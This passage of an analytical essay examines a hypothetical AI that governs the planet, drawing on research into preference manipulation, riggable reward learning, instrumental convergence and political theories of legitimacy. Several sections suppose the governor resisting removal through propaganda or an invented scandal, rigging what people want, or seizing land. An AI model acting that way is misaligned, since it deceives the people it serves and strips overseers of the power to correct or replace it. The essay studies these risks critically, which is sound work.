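Suppose U is the amount of water people get as a share of the amount they expect. Households expect 200 litres a day and receive 150, so the score is 75 per cent. If the governor persuades them to expect only 150, the ordinary score rises to 100 per cent. The path-specific score stays at 75 per cent because it still uses the 200 litres they would otherwise have expected. If the governor repairs the pipes and delivers 180 litres, the path-specific score rises to 90 per cent.

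Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but somebody is standing on the short route, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. The path-specific agent calculates its score as if the person were still there, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent does take the short route, so it can respond to a change that it has no incentive to cause.

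The method needs a baseline for how people's preferences would have developed anyway. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set one:

- Simulate what people would have come to want under a trusted default policy, which they consider the most principled option.
- Use a rule for how such preferences usually develop.
- Keep preferences as they are now, which works if they would have changed little.

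For an AI governor, the last option resembles initial reward and may bring back lock-in. The rule would have to come from history, which has no example of a population governed by a planetary AI. The simulation also needs a default policy, which is hard to define for a system that runs the schools, the media and the economy. Continuing the last human government's lessons and broadcasts might be a reasonable default for five years. After forty years, those lessons would be preparing children for jobs that no longer existed, and many citizens would never have been born under the default.

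Experiments generally can't fill the gap. A new reservoir changes both how much water people get and how much they expect. The path-specific score combines the water supply of a valley that has the reservoir with the expectations of a valley that doesn't, a combination no real valley has. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond a single step, such effects can be measured only in simulation or with further assumptions.

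The builders could keep a few valleys under human schools and human broadcasters and measure expectations there. This would be better than guessing, but people in those valleys would still trade with their neighbours and hear their news. Worse, the governor would gain by influencing them, because lower expectations in those valleys would raise its score everywhere. Farquhar and colleagues require that the baseline not depend on the system's own action, even indirectly. A governor of the whole planet could hardly meet this requirement with living people. A forecast that the builders completed before the governor took power could meet it, but would become less accurate every year.

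Even a poor forecast of what people will want can remove the incentive to manipulate them, because the governor cannot change the forecast. But the governor will then serve the predicted wants instead of the real ones. If the forecast is that everyone will want a daily bath in 2080, and by then people would rather leave the water in their rivers, the governor will still supply it for baths.

### Drift without a motive

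Even with a perfect baseline, a governor could change people by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on the simulated news site built by Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. They treated readers' interests as delicate, but let the recommender build readers' loyalty by serving them well. All three baselines slowed the change in readers' interests, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15 per cent more training time.

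The simulated readers' interests still drifted, because the readers became keener on whatever they saw. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more by showing readers the same topics repeatedly. Krueger and colleagues had proposed moving recommenders between groups of readers so that none could benefit from the changes it caused. In this test, the moves slowed the drift at first, but they also made the recommenders more accurate, and interests eventually drifted further than they did without the moves.

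Removing an AI's incentive to manipulate people is enough to protect them only if they are what Farquhar and colleagues call "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm them. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves even though others try to influence them in many directions. But that evidence comes from a world with many competing influences, and people governed by a single AI might have only one.

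The builders also have to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. Letting a news site earn its readers' loyalty seems harmless, but a governor rewarded for its people's loyalty might find it easier to teach them to be loyal than to govern well enough to deserve it.

### Keeping the governor unsure

Another approach is to give the governor no fixed objective. In an assistance game, which Stuart Russell has championed, the machine has to serve people's preferences without knowing what they are. It treats what people say and do as evidence of those preferences, so it has a reason to ask before it acts.

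Suppose a dam is worth 10 if people want it and −30 if they don't, and the governor is 80 per cent sure that they do. If it builds without asking, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If it asks first and builds only after a yes, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Asking adds 6, so the governor asks even though nobody can force it to. As it becomes more certain of what people want, it gains less from asking. At 99 per cent, asking adds only 0.3, and a slow or expensive referendum may no longer seem worthwhile.

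The calculation also assumes that the governor can't influence the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when a system learns its goal and pursues it at the same time. In the main example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The child would earn 10 points as a banker and 1 as a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child scores more by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process "riggable", because the learner can push it towards a goal that is easier to achieve. A governor that found dams easier to build than pipes could rig its learning by asking the city, rather than the villagers, about the dam.

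Requiring that the governor's choices make no difference, on average, to the goal it learns isn't enough to remove the incentive to manipulate, as Armstrong and colleagues show with a chess example. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and normally it then wants its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the goals, so that it will want its opponent to win. Either way, the chance that it will end up wanting white to win is one half, so the average goal is the same. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps. In the same way, a governor could persuade the valleys nearest the pipes to want piped water and the remote ones to prefer wells, while keeping the share that want piped water at exactly half.

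Armstrong and colleagues also set a stronger requirement, that the learning process be "uninfluenceable". The goal then depends only on facts outside the learner's control, so asking a question can reveal the goal but not change it. If both parents are certain to agree, for example, the child gains nothing by choosing which one to ask. Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as basing the goal on what would have happened if the agent had not acted. An AI governor designed this way would again need to know what people would have wanted without its influence.

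People may not always have a settled preference for an AI governor to discover. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people often form their preferences while answering questions about them. For example, more people favour a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. If a governor asked people about a new reservoir, its wording could partly create the preference it was trying to discover. A governor that is uncertain about its objective has a reason to delay irreversible projects, but it could still gain by influencing the evidence of what people want.

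### Protecting people's power to choose

All these remedies assume that people's preferences, at some time or in some imagined history, are the right target. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that this is a mistake. They define human agency to include people's power to control their present and future social, political and economic goals. A system that only tries to fulfil people's intentions can succeed by narrowing them, and they expect a powerful optimiser to tend to do this even if it doesn't seek power for itself. They therefore want AI systems to protect agency as a separate objective, even at the expense of economic benefits.

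The evidence from Mitelut and colleagues includes simulations of people who receive recommendations from an AI. The AI uses temporal-difference learning, adjusting its estimate of an action's value whenever the result differs from what it predicted. Mitelut and colleagues assume that the AI is truthful, does not coerce anyone, and aims at what people intend. Even so, small random biases can grow and reduce people's agency. To illustrate, suppose wheat and barley are equally good, but wheat happens to do better in the first year. An AI that then recommends wheat gets little evidence about barley, so it may never learn that barley is just as good.

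In another simulation, where the AI could also affect people's values, it changed them drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. A weak influence can have the larger effect over time if it is steady and the others are random. For example, if other influences push a person's view up or down by 1 point at random each day, they typically move it about 20 points in 400 days, because most of the pushes cancel out. A steady push of 0.05 points a day also moves it 20 points in that time, and has the larger effect from then on.

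Mitelut and colleagues propose a fixed limit on how much an AI may influence people's values. In their simulations, honest advice can reduce people's agency, but this result depends on the assumptions they chose and on deliberately simple environments. The simulations do not show how strongly a real AI would affect people's values, or how well people would resist.

The proposal also requires somebody to decide what counts as agency. Counting the options available to people would be a poor measure, because a governor could offer many brands of bottled water but no say over the reservoir. Asking people whether they feel in control isn't reliable either, since Mitelut and colleagues argue that the feeling can be manipulated. They conclude that AI systems must increasingly take over the evaluation from humans. This would let an AI governor define its subjects' freedom. One person's agency can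 also conflict with another's, as when a farmer's freedom to drill a well leaves the next farmer's well dry, so the governor would again have to weigh people's claims.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) offers more detailed criteria. It proposes that builders regulate how AI systems influence the development of people's preferences, instead of trying to satisfy those preferences as they stand. People's values should remain coherent and grounded in knowledge, people should endorse them on reflection, and the system should empower people and face limits on manipulation. The paper also separates preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals to identity and lasting values, which would help distinguish some cases. A governor that got people to take shorter showers would be changing a habit, while one that taught them that asking for water was shameful would be changing who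 they thought they were.

But someone has to judge whether each criterion is met. The converted Bob may have coherent beliefs and endorse them on reflection, but whether they count as grounded in knowledge depends on who checks the facts, and the governor controls the schools that teach people how to check. The paper's account of preferences implies that no system that shapes how people interact is neutral. If that is right, no governor can avoid influencing its people, and somebody has to decide which influences are acceptable.

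A short list of protected freedoms, such as changing jobs, publishing criticism and teaching one's own children, may be safer than a measure of agency. The list would miss subtle losses of agency, but people could check for themselves whether they still had each freedom.

### The trouble with schools

A rule against manipulation does not remove the incentive to manipulate. Similarly, a hospital that pays surgeons for each operation gives them a reason to operate needlessly. If it bans needless operations, surgeons still have that reason and may look for borderline cases that the ban does not clearly cover. Paying a salary instead removes the reason, though a surgeon may still operate needlessly by mistake. A rule against manipulation works like the ban, and a path-specific objective works like the salary. An AI governor would need both, because the objective alone would not prevent unintended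 changes to people, and a powerful optimiser that still had a reason to manipulate would search for whatever the rule had failed to define.

Either protection can also block influence that people value. An anti-smoking campaign works by making people want fewer cigarettes. If the governor gets no credit for effects it achieves by changing preferences, it gets none for the lives the campaign saves, so it has no reason to run one. Teaching children to read, or to tolerate a neighbour's religion, also changes what they will want. *Constructive Alignment* points out that societies deliberately shape such preferences through civic education and public health, and consider this part of those institutions' purpose.

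No formula based only on people's scores can separate these cases from propaganda. Carroll and colleagues observe that if the right answer is to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, every formula of this kind gets one of them wrong. Separating the two cases requires information beyond the scores, such as whether the method informs people or deceives them.

The builders could make exceptions by listing the preferences that the governor may change, such as a taste for cigarettes. School curricula and advertising laws already serve as lists of this kind in human societies, and people argue about them constantly. Someone would have to revise the governor's list as new questions came up. A governor that revised its own list would gain by adding whichever preferences were easiest to change, so the list would protect people only if it were controlled by someone the governor could not overrule.

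## Whether a sole ruler would need people's work or approval

The builders in these examples tried to make the governor serve people, but suppose they failed and its objective gave people's welfare no weight. The governor might still treat people well if it needed something from them, as a farmer with no affection for his cows still feeds them. It could need their work to achieve its objective, or their approval if they could remove it.

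### Bandits who settle down

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, by the economist Mancur Olson (1993), gives the best-known account of what a selfish ruler gains from prosperous subjects. One of its examples is Feng Yu-hsiang, a warlord in 1920s China who taxed people heavily but also used his army to suppress bandits. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the roving bandits, even though he robbed them continuously and the bandits soon left.

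Olson argued that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind. Villagers who expect him to take everything grow very little, so he finds little to steal. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can take a share every year. If he leaves the villagers enough to make planting worthwhile, they grow more, and his share is larger than the entire harvest would have been otherwise. He also gains by preventing murder, and by building anything that raises his share by more than it costs to build. Olson called this stake in the subjects' prosperity an "encompassing interest".

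How much a ruler does for his subjects depends on his share of their income. If he takes a third, he receives a third of whatever a new dam adds. He will build a dam that costs 10 and adds 40, because he receives about 13. He won't build one that costs 10 and adds 20, because he would receive less than 7, even though the valley would be better off with it.

The ruler will also raise taxes until a further rise would reduce his revenue. If that point is a tax rate of one third, his last dollar of tax shrinks the national income by three dollars. He loses a third of that in revenue, so he breaks even. Olson compared him with a ruling majority that also earns a third of the national income by working and trading. At that rate, the majority would lose another dollar in earnings, so it would choose a lower tax. An encompassing interest therefore keeps a ruler from ruining his subjects, but he still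 taxes them more than a ruling majority would.

Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the settled bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, and offers Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. This is a good objection to the theory as history, but it is weaker when the theory is applied to an AI, which might pursue its objective more consistently than any dictator. However, that objective need not be revenue, and the AI would protect its subjects' output only as far as it found that output useful.

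### How patient the ruler has to be

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) applies Olson's idea to an AI far more capable than people. This AI gives human welfare zero weight and tries to make as many paperclips as possible, which requires zinc that people own. If governments could punish it for stealing, it would buy the zinc. If rival AIs ruled elsewhere, it would limit its thefts so that people did not move away. A single AI governing the planet would correspond to Thompson's third case, a monopolist that people can neither punish nor escape.

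In each period the monopolist can trade, tax or seize everything. It never trades, because in the model taxing always brings in more. Seizing everything yields S once, but people then have little reason to produce, so the monopolist gets a smaller amount, s, in each later period. Taxing yields T, an amount between s and S, in every period.

The choice depends on the ruler's discount factor, δ, which is how much one unit in the next period is worth to it now. With a δ of 0.9, 100 units next period are worth 90 now, and 100 units the period after that are worth 81. Adding up all the periods gives

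taxing: T / (1 − δ)

seizing: S + δs / (1 − δ)

Taxing is worth at least as much as seizing if

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

Suppose that seizing everything yields 100 at first and 10 in each later period. The table compares a steady tax of 30 with a steady tax of 12.

| Tax per period (T) | Value of taxing if δ = 0.9 | Value of seizing if δ = 0.9 | Lowest δ at which the ruler taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
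| 30 | 300 | 190 | 0.78 |
| 12 | 120 | 190 | 0.98 |

T is what the ruler gets from people's work after leaving them enough to keep working. It might fall from 30 to 12 if machines took over most of the useful jobs. The rulers in the first and second rows are equally patient and have the same objective, but the second seizes everything because people are less useful to it. If T fell to 10, the threshold would reach 1, and the ruler would seize everything however patient it was.

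Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But a system that will exist for a long time may still give little weight to the distant future, since its objective could count only the next ten years. The risk of losing power has the same effect as impatience. Olson observed that a ruler who expects a short reign has a reason to confiscate whatever he can, and so becomes a roving bandit again. In the example, a governor that valued all periods equally but had a one-in-four chance of losing power in each would act as if δ were 0.75, so it would seize everything even when T was 30. When T was 12, a risk of 3 per cent per period would be enough to make it do so.

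Thompson adds that building short-sighted AI may backfire. An AI governor that counts only this month's results has no reason to leave farmers seed for next year. Using a short horizon to protect against manipulation is therefore dangerous unless the AI's objective also gives weight to people's welfare.

A patient ruler might even limit its own power. Thompson suggests that it could promise a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, so that people would invest more and it would have more to tax. Olson had already pointed out that an autocrat has no independent judges to enforce such promises. An AI governor would have the same problem. It might gain a reputation for keeping its word over a century, but people would have to trust it before then.

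People would also have only modest protection in this model. Thompson accepts that the AI might be a slave-owner, providing food, healthcare and education only as far as they increased what it could extract from people. It would have a reason to treat a miner's broken leg but much less reason to care for a retired miner, though younger miners might work harder if they expected the same care.

### When institutions stop needing people

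Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that human institutions have served people partly because the institutions needed them. People openly steer institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. States have also depended on people for taxes, soldiers and officials, which gave even selfish governments a reason to invest in schools and extend political rights. A totalitarian state still depends on guards who can refuse orders.

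If AI takes over this work, these reasons weaken, even if the constitution stays the same and nobody seizes power. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Such a state can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal, and its citizens, who pay little tax, take less part in politics.

The comparison suggests what would happen if a state needed its citizens less, but not how strong the effect would be. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can survive a large income from oil. But Norway's courts and parliament can still overrule its government, and nobody would have that power over an AI governor.

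Kulveit and colleagues write mainly about many AI systems spreading through companies and governments, but their argument applies at least as well to a single ruler. They agree with Thompson that depending on people can keep the powerful from harming them, but disagree about whether that dependence would last. In terms of Thompson's model, they expect AI to push T towards zero.

Olson wrote in his article that hunter-gatherer bands had little or no incentive to keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own needs to justify guarding him. A ruler may therefore leave people alone if it has no use for them. Thompson similarly argues that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal from people.

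A self-sufficient AI could still harm people as a side effect, for instance by polluting their water. Thompson suggests that people might pay it to stop, and that worse damage would give them more reason to find a way to pay. But this shows only that they would be willing to pay, and they would have nothing to offer an AI that really needed nothing from them.

An AI ruler might also have a use for the land people live on. Thompson's model assumes that a ruler gets less from a mine after driving its owners to despair, because they stop working hard. If robots could run the seized mine, the ruler might get 40 in every later period, compared with 30 from taxing the owners. However patient it was, it would then do better by seizing the mine in every period.

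### What comparative advantage guarantees

Thompson relies on comparative advantage, the principle that each party should do the work for which it gives up the least elsewhere. He does not assume that people could do anything better than the AI. A superintelligence might mine zinc more efficiently than any person but have better uses for its computing power, such as designing spacecraft. It would then gain by leaving the zinc to people, whose output it could tax.

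*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, illustrates the principle with a doctor. A given amount of computing power can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. If the AI sees the patient, it gives up $2,000 of engineering to produce $1,000 of medicine, so it does better to leave the patient to the human, even though its appointment would be worth five times as much.

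Comparative advantage implies that people could have something useful to do, but not that they could live on what they earned. Barnett (2025) points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that the principle is compatible with any wage, however low. Suppose a machine can do a labourer's daily work with computing power worth $1, and a day's food costs $3. The labourer may still have a comparative advantage in digging, but nobody will pay more than $1 for a day of it. Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar result in *We Won't be Missed*, using a model where machines can do all valuable work. Wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to reproduce what people do, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. The falling share alone does not imply poverty, because a small share of an enormous income could still be a good wage.

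Barnett's case for low wages depends on resources that investment cannot increase. He describes an economy's output as

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

where L is labour, including AI workers, K is machinery and buildings, W is land and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1. If L and K both grow a hundredfold while land stays fixed, wages change by a factor of 100⁻ᶜ. With c at 0.2, they fall by about 60 per cent, unless technology improves enough to make up the difference. Barnett thinks technology could do so for many years, but not for ever, because it has physical limits. He guesses that there is a one-in-three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. These are personal estimates, and the model does not produce them.

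Noahpinion replies to such worries that cheap computing power does not make people worthless. A richer society demands more from its AI, so the best use of each machine becomes more valuable, and using it for ordinary jobs means giving up more. This argument holds as long as something specific to AI, such as the supply of chips, limits how much of it there can be. Limits on energy or land are different because people need those too. Noahpinion concedes this, using the example of horses. They kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but their owners got rid of most of them because stables took up valuable urban land and the animals took up people's time. As *On comparative advantage and AGI* puts it, "there is no iron law of economics" that guarantees enough jobs or adequate pay.

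However, automation does not always make land more expensive. According to *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), the rent on scarce things like land rises only if total real spending on automated goods falls. If clothes drop to a tenth of their price, people who buy twice as many have money left over to bid for land, but people who buy twenty times as many have less to spend on land than before. This result applies to markets, and a governor could allocate land by order instead.

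The governor would be choosing between uses of the same land. Suppose machines on a family's fields would produce 50 units a year toward the governor's objective, while the family produces 5. Comparative advantage can determine which work the family should do if it stays, but it gives no reason to let the family stay, because the theory assumes two parties who already exist and own something.

The more hopeful economists assume that somebody else would protect the family. Noahpinion expects most governments to stop AI from taking the energy people need to live, and recommends limits on data centres. Barnett notes that people with no useful wage could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity. These answers are reasonable under human governments, but an AI governor would have to stop itself from taking land that it would benefit from taking, and people could rely on dividends only as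 long as it respected their property.

People might remain useful in some jobs for a long time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that human advantage will narrow to physical work and work whose results are hard to measure, and that both areas will shrink. A ruler that cared about serving people would also need them to reveal what they wanted by making choices, as Hayek's defenders argue. But a ruler whose goal was to make paperclips would have no use for that information. Comparative advantage suggests that people's work would keep some value, but it would only weakly protect them from a ruler that could use their land.

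### Staying in power

An AI governor might need people's approval even if it did not need their labour. It could have the final say over every law and still depend on human engineers not to shut down its power stations. If enough people wanted it gone, they might be able to remove it. It would then benefit from keeping them content, which it could do by governing well or by changing their beliefs.

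This incentive does not depend on the governor's objective, which could be making paperclips, filling reservoirs or keeping children healthy. Suppose it expects to achieve 100 units of its objective if it stays in power and 20 if somebody replaces it. It has a 60 per cent chance of staying, and a propaganda campaign that uses up 5 units would raise that to 90 per cent. Without the campaign it expects 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68 units. With the campaign it expects 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 − 5 = 87.

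The gain would disappear if a successor pursued the objective almost as well. If the governor expected 96 units under its replacement, the campaign would add only 1.2 units, less than the 5 it would use up. But people usually want to remove a ruler because they want something different, so the governors most likely to be removed would often lose the most from it.

Better measurement would not remove this incentive. Even for a governor scored on accurate water meters, the following path leads to its score:

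decision → broadcasts → public opinion → governor stays in power → water supply → meter readings → score

A path-specific objective, which gives the governor no credit for effects it achieves by changing people's opinions, would have to cover their opinions of the governor too. The builders could easily protect people's opinions about water but overlook their opinions of the governor.

This reasoning is an example of what AI researchers call instrumental convergence, the thesis that some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, help with many different final goals. A system that can plan and understands its own situation could recognise that it will achieve little if people remove it. Many researchers go further and argue that advanced AI would therefore seek power and might permanently disempower humanity.

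The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this conclusion needs a strong version of the thesis that nobody has established. In his view, neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking are enough to support it. Power could be useful for many goals without an AI pursuing it at humanity's expense.

A ruler facing removal would gain by influencing public opinion if it would achieve less after its removal and if the campaign were effective enough to justify the resources it used. Whether a real system would act on this incentive depends on how its builders trained it and on what else its objective rewards.

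Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the instrumental convergence thesis but doubts that it predicts much in general. Without knowing an AI's goals, we often can't say which of its options gives it more power. For example, one option might lead to more money and another to more political influence. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An AI governor would be close to having such power, so these general doubts are less reassuring for it than for a chatbot.

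### Manipulation for people's own good

A governor that cared about people could reach the same conclusion. Suppose it runs a strict rationing scheme during a drought, and an opposition movement promises to end the scheme and remove the governor. The governor expects 1,000 people to die if the movement wins. It can cut the movement's chance of winning from 40 per cent to 10 per cent by inventing a scandal about its leaders. The governor therefore estimates that the lie would save 300 lives on average.

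Asimov's Machines make a similar choice when they quietly move their opponents out of positions of influence, reasoning that losing the Machines would harm humanity. The lie is still manipulation, because voters would reject the method if they understood it. A governor that cared more about human life would have a stronger reason to lie, unless it also valued honesty or people's right to choose.

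Suppose the governor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the movement would save 1,000 lives rather than cause 1,000 deaths. The lie would still save 0.3 × (0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 1,000) = 180 lives on average, so moderate doubt would not stop the governor from lying. It would stop if its confidence that the movement would cause the deaths fell below 50 per cent. That could happen if it treated people's wish to remove it as strong evidence that it had misjudged what was good for them, as a machine in an assistance game might. But a governor confident in its own forecasts could explain the protests as a misunderstanding.

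A governor with a faulty objective would also conclude that people needed it. Suppose its objective counts harvests but not wetlands, and the opposition wants to restore the wetlands. By that measure the opposition would make things worse, so the governor would see its own removal as a disaster for the public. An inspector could find that it was sincerely trying to protect people from a bad successor and still not know whether the successor was bad.

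Some people want an AI to resist removal for a good cause. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that whoever controls a superintelligence could defeat any opposition, so democracy might survive only if the AI protected it. The AI would then have to refuse orders to abolish people's liberties, even from its makers. The essay acknowledges that if the designers made a mistake, they could no longer correct it. For instance, the AI might mistakenly treat every proposal to change the constitution as an attack on democracy.

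A commenter on the essay doubts that elections would mean much, since a superintelligence could legally steer public opinion to whatever result it wanted. Another replies that it might be easier to move people towards things they would like on reflection than towards arbitrary goals, which would give a well-meaning governor an advantage over a bad one. This is a conjecture, and the experiments on political persuasion give it little support, since the more persuasive chatbots tended to be less accurate.

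### A ruler that needs neither

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken people's approval as a check on the state, because automated police and soldiers would not refuse orders and good surveillance could stop a revolt before it began. If nobody could remove the governor, its survival would no longer depend on public opinion. A governor making paperclips with its own robots would then have no reason to deceive people or to feed them, so people could not conclude from its honesty that they were safe.

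Security in power therefore has mixed effects. While people's work is still valuable, a secure ruler can wait to benefit from their future work, so it has less reason to plunder them now. It also has less reason to run propaganda. But it no longer needs to govern well to keep its position, and once machines have replaced human workers, patience gives it no reason to treat people better.

A governor scored on people's satisfaction would still gain by making them easier to please, even if it needed neither their work nor their permission to rule. Because its score comes from their answers, it would also have a reason to keep them alive, which the paperclip maker lacks. How far that protects them depends on how the builders calculate the score. If they add up everyone's satisfaction, each contented person raises the total. If they take the average, the governor would score higher without a villager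 who always answers 3 out of 10.

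## Whether people could consent to such a ruler, challenge it or replace it

If an AI governor needed nothing from the villager who always answers 3 out of 10, her safety would depend entirely on the objective its builders gave it. Under many human governments, she could also vote, sue or complain to a newspaper. Those powers are much of what makes a government belong to the people under it. Anyone who wants an AI governor has to provide equivalent powers or explain why people could do without them.

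### Rule by the competent

The oldest explanation is that some people know better. Plato argued in the *Republic* that philosophers should rule a city because they understand what is good for it. The political scientist Robert Dahl called this idea "guardianship" and examined it at length in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). It still has defenders, such as the philosopher Jason Brennan, who argues that many voters know too little about politics to be trusted with an equal say.

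Dahl replied that guardians would have to know what is good for people, know how to bring it about, and care about it more than about their own advantage. He thought no human group could meet these demands in practice. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that a superintelligent machine might have the required knowledge, so the case against guardianship would have to rest on something else.

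Part of Dahl's case still holds, because technical knowledge does not settle how much risk people should bear. Suppose one design for a dam has about a 1 per cent chance of failing over a century, and a stronger design costs twice as much and has about a 0.1 per cent chance. An AI may estimate these risks more accurately than any engineer, but the estimates don't determine how much the city should pay to make the villages downstream safer.

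The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring authority from expertise. A doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but that does not give her the right to perform it against his will. The comparison with government is imperfect, since a patient who refuses an operation mostly harms himself, while a farmer who ignores the water plan takes water from his neighbours. Somebody needs the authority to stop the farmer, preferably somebody competent, but on Estlund's argument competence alone does not decide who that should be.

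### The kind master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues that freedom is non-domination, so people can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them. By his definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the more powerful party to take account of the interests and opinions of the people affected.

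Suppose two towns receive the same amount of water every day for a century. In the first, the governor could close the sluices at will, though it never does. In the second, if the governor closed them, a court could order them reopened and enforce the order. Pettit would count only the second town as free, although most people would say that nobody interfered with either. He does not object to all coercion. A tax law interferes with people, but it need not dominate them if they can effectively contest it.

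Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligent machines. The computer pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Much of the research on AI safety aims to make such machines kind. Sparrow answers that the pets of kind owners are still pets, because they run and play only as long as their owners allow it.

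A friendly AI might consult people and then carry out whatever they decided. Sparrow accepts that this would help, but says that power is compatible with freedom only if the ruler has to justify its decisions and people can stop it when they are not convinced. People can overthrow a government as a last resort, but they could not overthrow a superintelligence that could defeat every attempt to limit it, even if it consulted them.

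Sparrow also considers a machine guaranteed never to want to harm people. He thinks this is not enough, because the machine could still harm them if it wanted to. Its design would have to make it incapable of wanting to harm them. He doubts that anybody could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and warns that making its motives unchangeable would make it harder to correct if its idea of people's interests differed from theirs.

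This last argument relies on a very broad idea of domination. If a machine could never come to want anything, it is hard to see what people would still be depending on. Sparrow argues, more practically, that people who depend on a ruler's goodwill try to please the ruler. A farmer who is unsure how the governor treats critics may say he is satisfied when he isn't. The governor would then receive worse information about its performance, even if it had never punished anyone.

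### Being dominated for the right reasons

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's argument also applies to God. God, as many philosophers describe him, is more powerful than any machine, and people could not overrule or remove him. If nobody should want a friendly superintelligence to exist because it would dominate them, nobody should want God to exist either. Luck thinks that people who reject this conclusion should give up the premise that we ought to want complete freedom.

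Luck supports this by comparing two imaginary futures. In both, humanity becomes decadent and fearful and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comfort. In the first, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or enslaves all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can, and it prevents the attack. Luck considers the second clearly better, although its people are less free. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some uncontrolled power over their children, because removing it would deprive the children of intimacy and good care. Luck concludes that we should want to be "optimally" free, which means as free as we can be while someone can still stop us for the right reasons.

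This is a good reply to the claim that domination is always the worst outcome. Somebody living through a famine might reasonably choose to be well fed and dependent. But Luck's examples leave out how people would know what kind of ruler they had. Readers know that the AI in the second future acted for the right reasons because Luck tells them so. The people living in that future, like Byerley in Asimov's story, could not tell a benevolent machine from a faulty one. Philosophers can define God as perfectly good, but an AI's builders have to make it good and check that they succeeded. Parents answer to courts, and their authority ends when their children grow up.

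Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have such power. Both Luck and Sparrow accept that the machine would reduce people's freedom, so their disagreement is about whether anything could be worth that loss. Luck also notes that Pettit treats non-domination as a matter of degree, so a system that controlled only the sluices would dominate people less than one that also controlled their schools and courts.

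### Good results and consent that people can withdraw

A defender of AI government might say that good results are enough to make it legitimate. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Farmers, for example, have reason to avoid draining their aquifer. If they do this better by following the AI's pumping schedule than by each using their own judgement, the schedule has authority over them. The farmers must be able to tell whether the schedule works, even if they don't understand the hydrology.

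Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy for a governing AI, but sees two obstacles. The AI would change the world so much that people could hardly tell how they would have fared without it. It could also predict and influence the measures people used to judge it, and it might be the only one able to tell whether those measures were any good. This problem matters less for water than for schooling, or for anything that takes fifty years to go wrong.

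Consent might give the governor a right to rule that good results cannot. But if 70 per cent of the world's adults voted to install it, roughly half of the adults alive thirty years later would have been too young to vote or not yet born at the time. A single vote therefore can't give lasting consent, and people would need regular chances to withdraw it. The legal theorist Evan Fox-Decent compares a state's authority to that of a trustee, who looks after someone's affairs but may not have been chosen by them. Rost thinks this theory can accommodate an AI more easily than most theories can, but only as long as people can end the arrangement.

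A right to dismiss the governor could become worthless even if nobody repealed it. Suppose nobody has run the water system by hand for decades, and 200 units of harvest would be lost while people relearned how. If the governor does 5 units a year worse than a human authority would, people would need 40 years to recover that loss after dismissing it. Most voters would keep the governor, so it could go on governing that badly without risking removal. To keep the right valuable, people would have to pay for engineers, records and working controls that they hoped never to need.

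### When approval counts as evidence

If the governor kept winning these votes, the strength of the wins as evidence that it ruled well would depend on how voters came to approve of it. Its supporters would cite the wins as proof.

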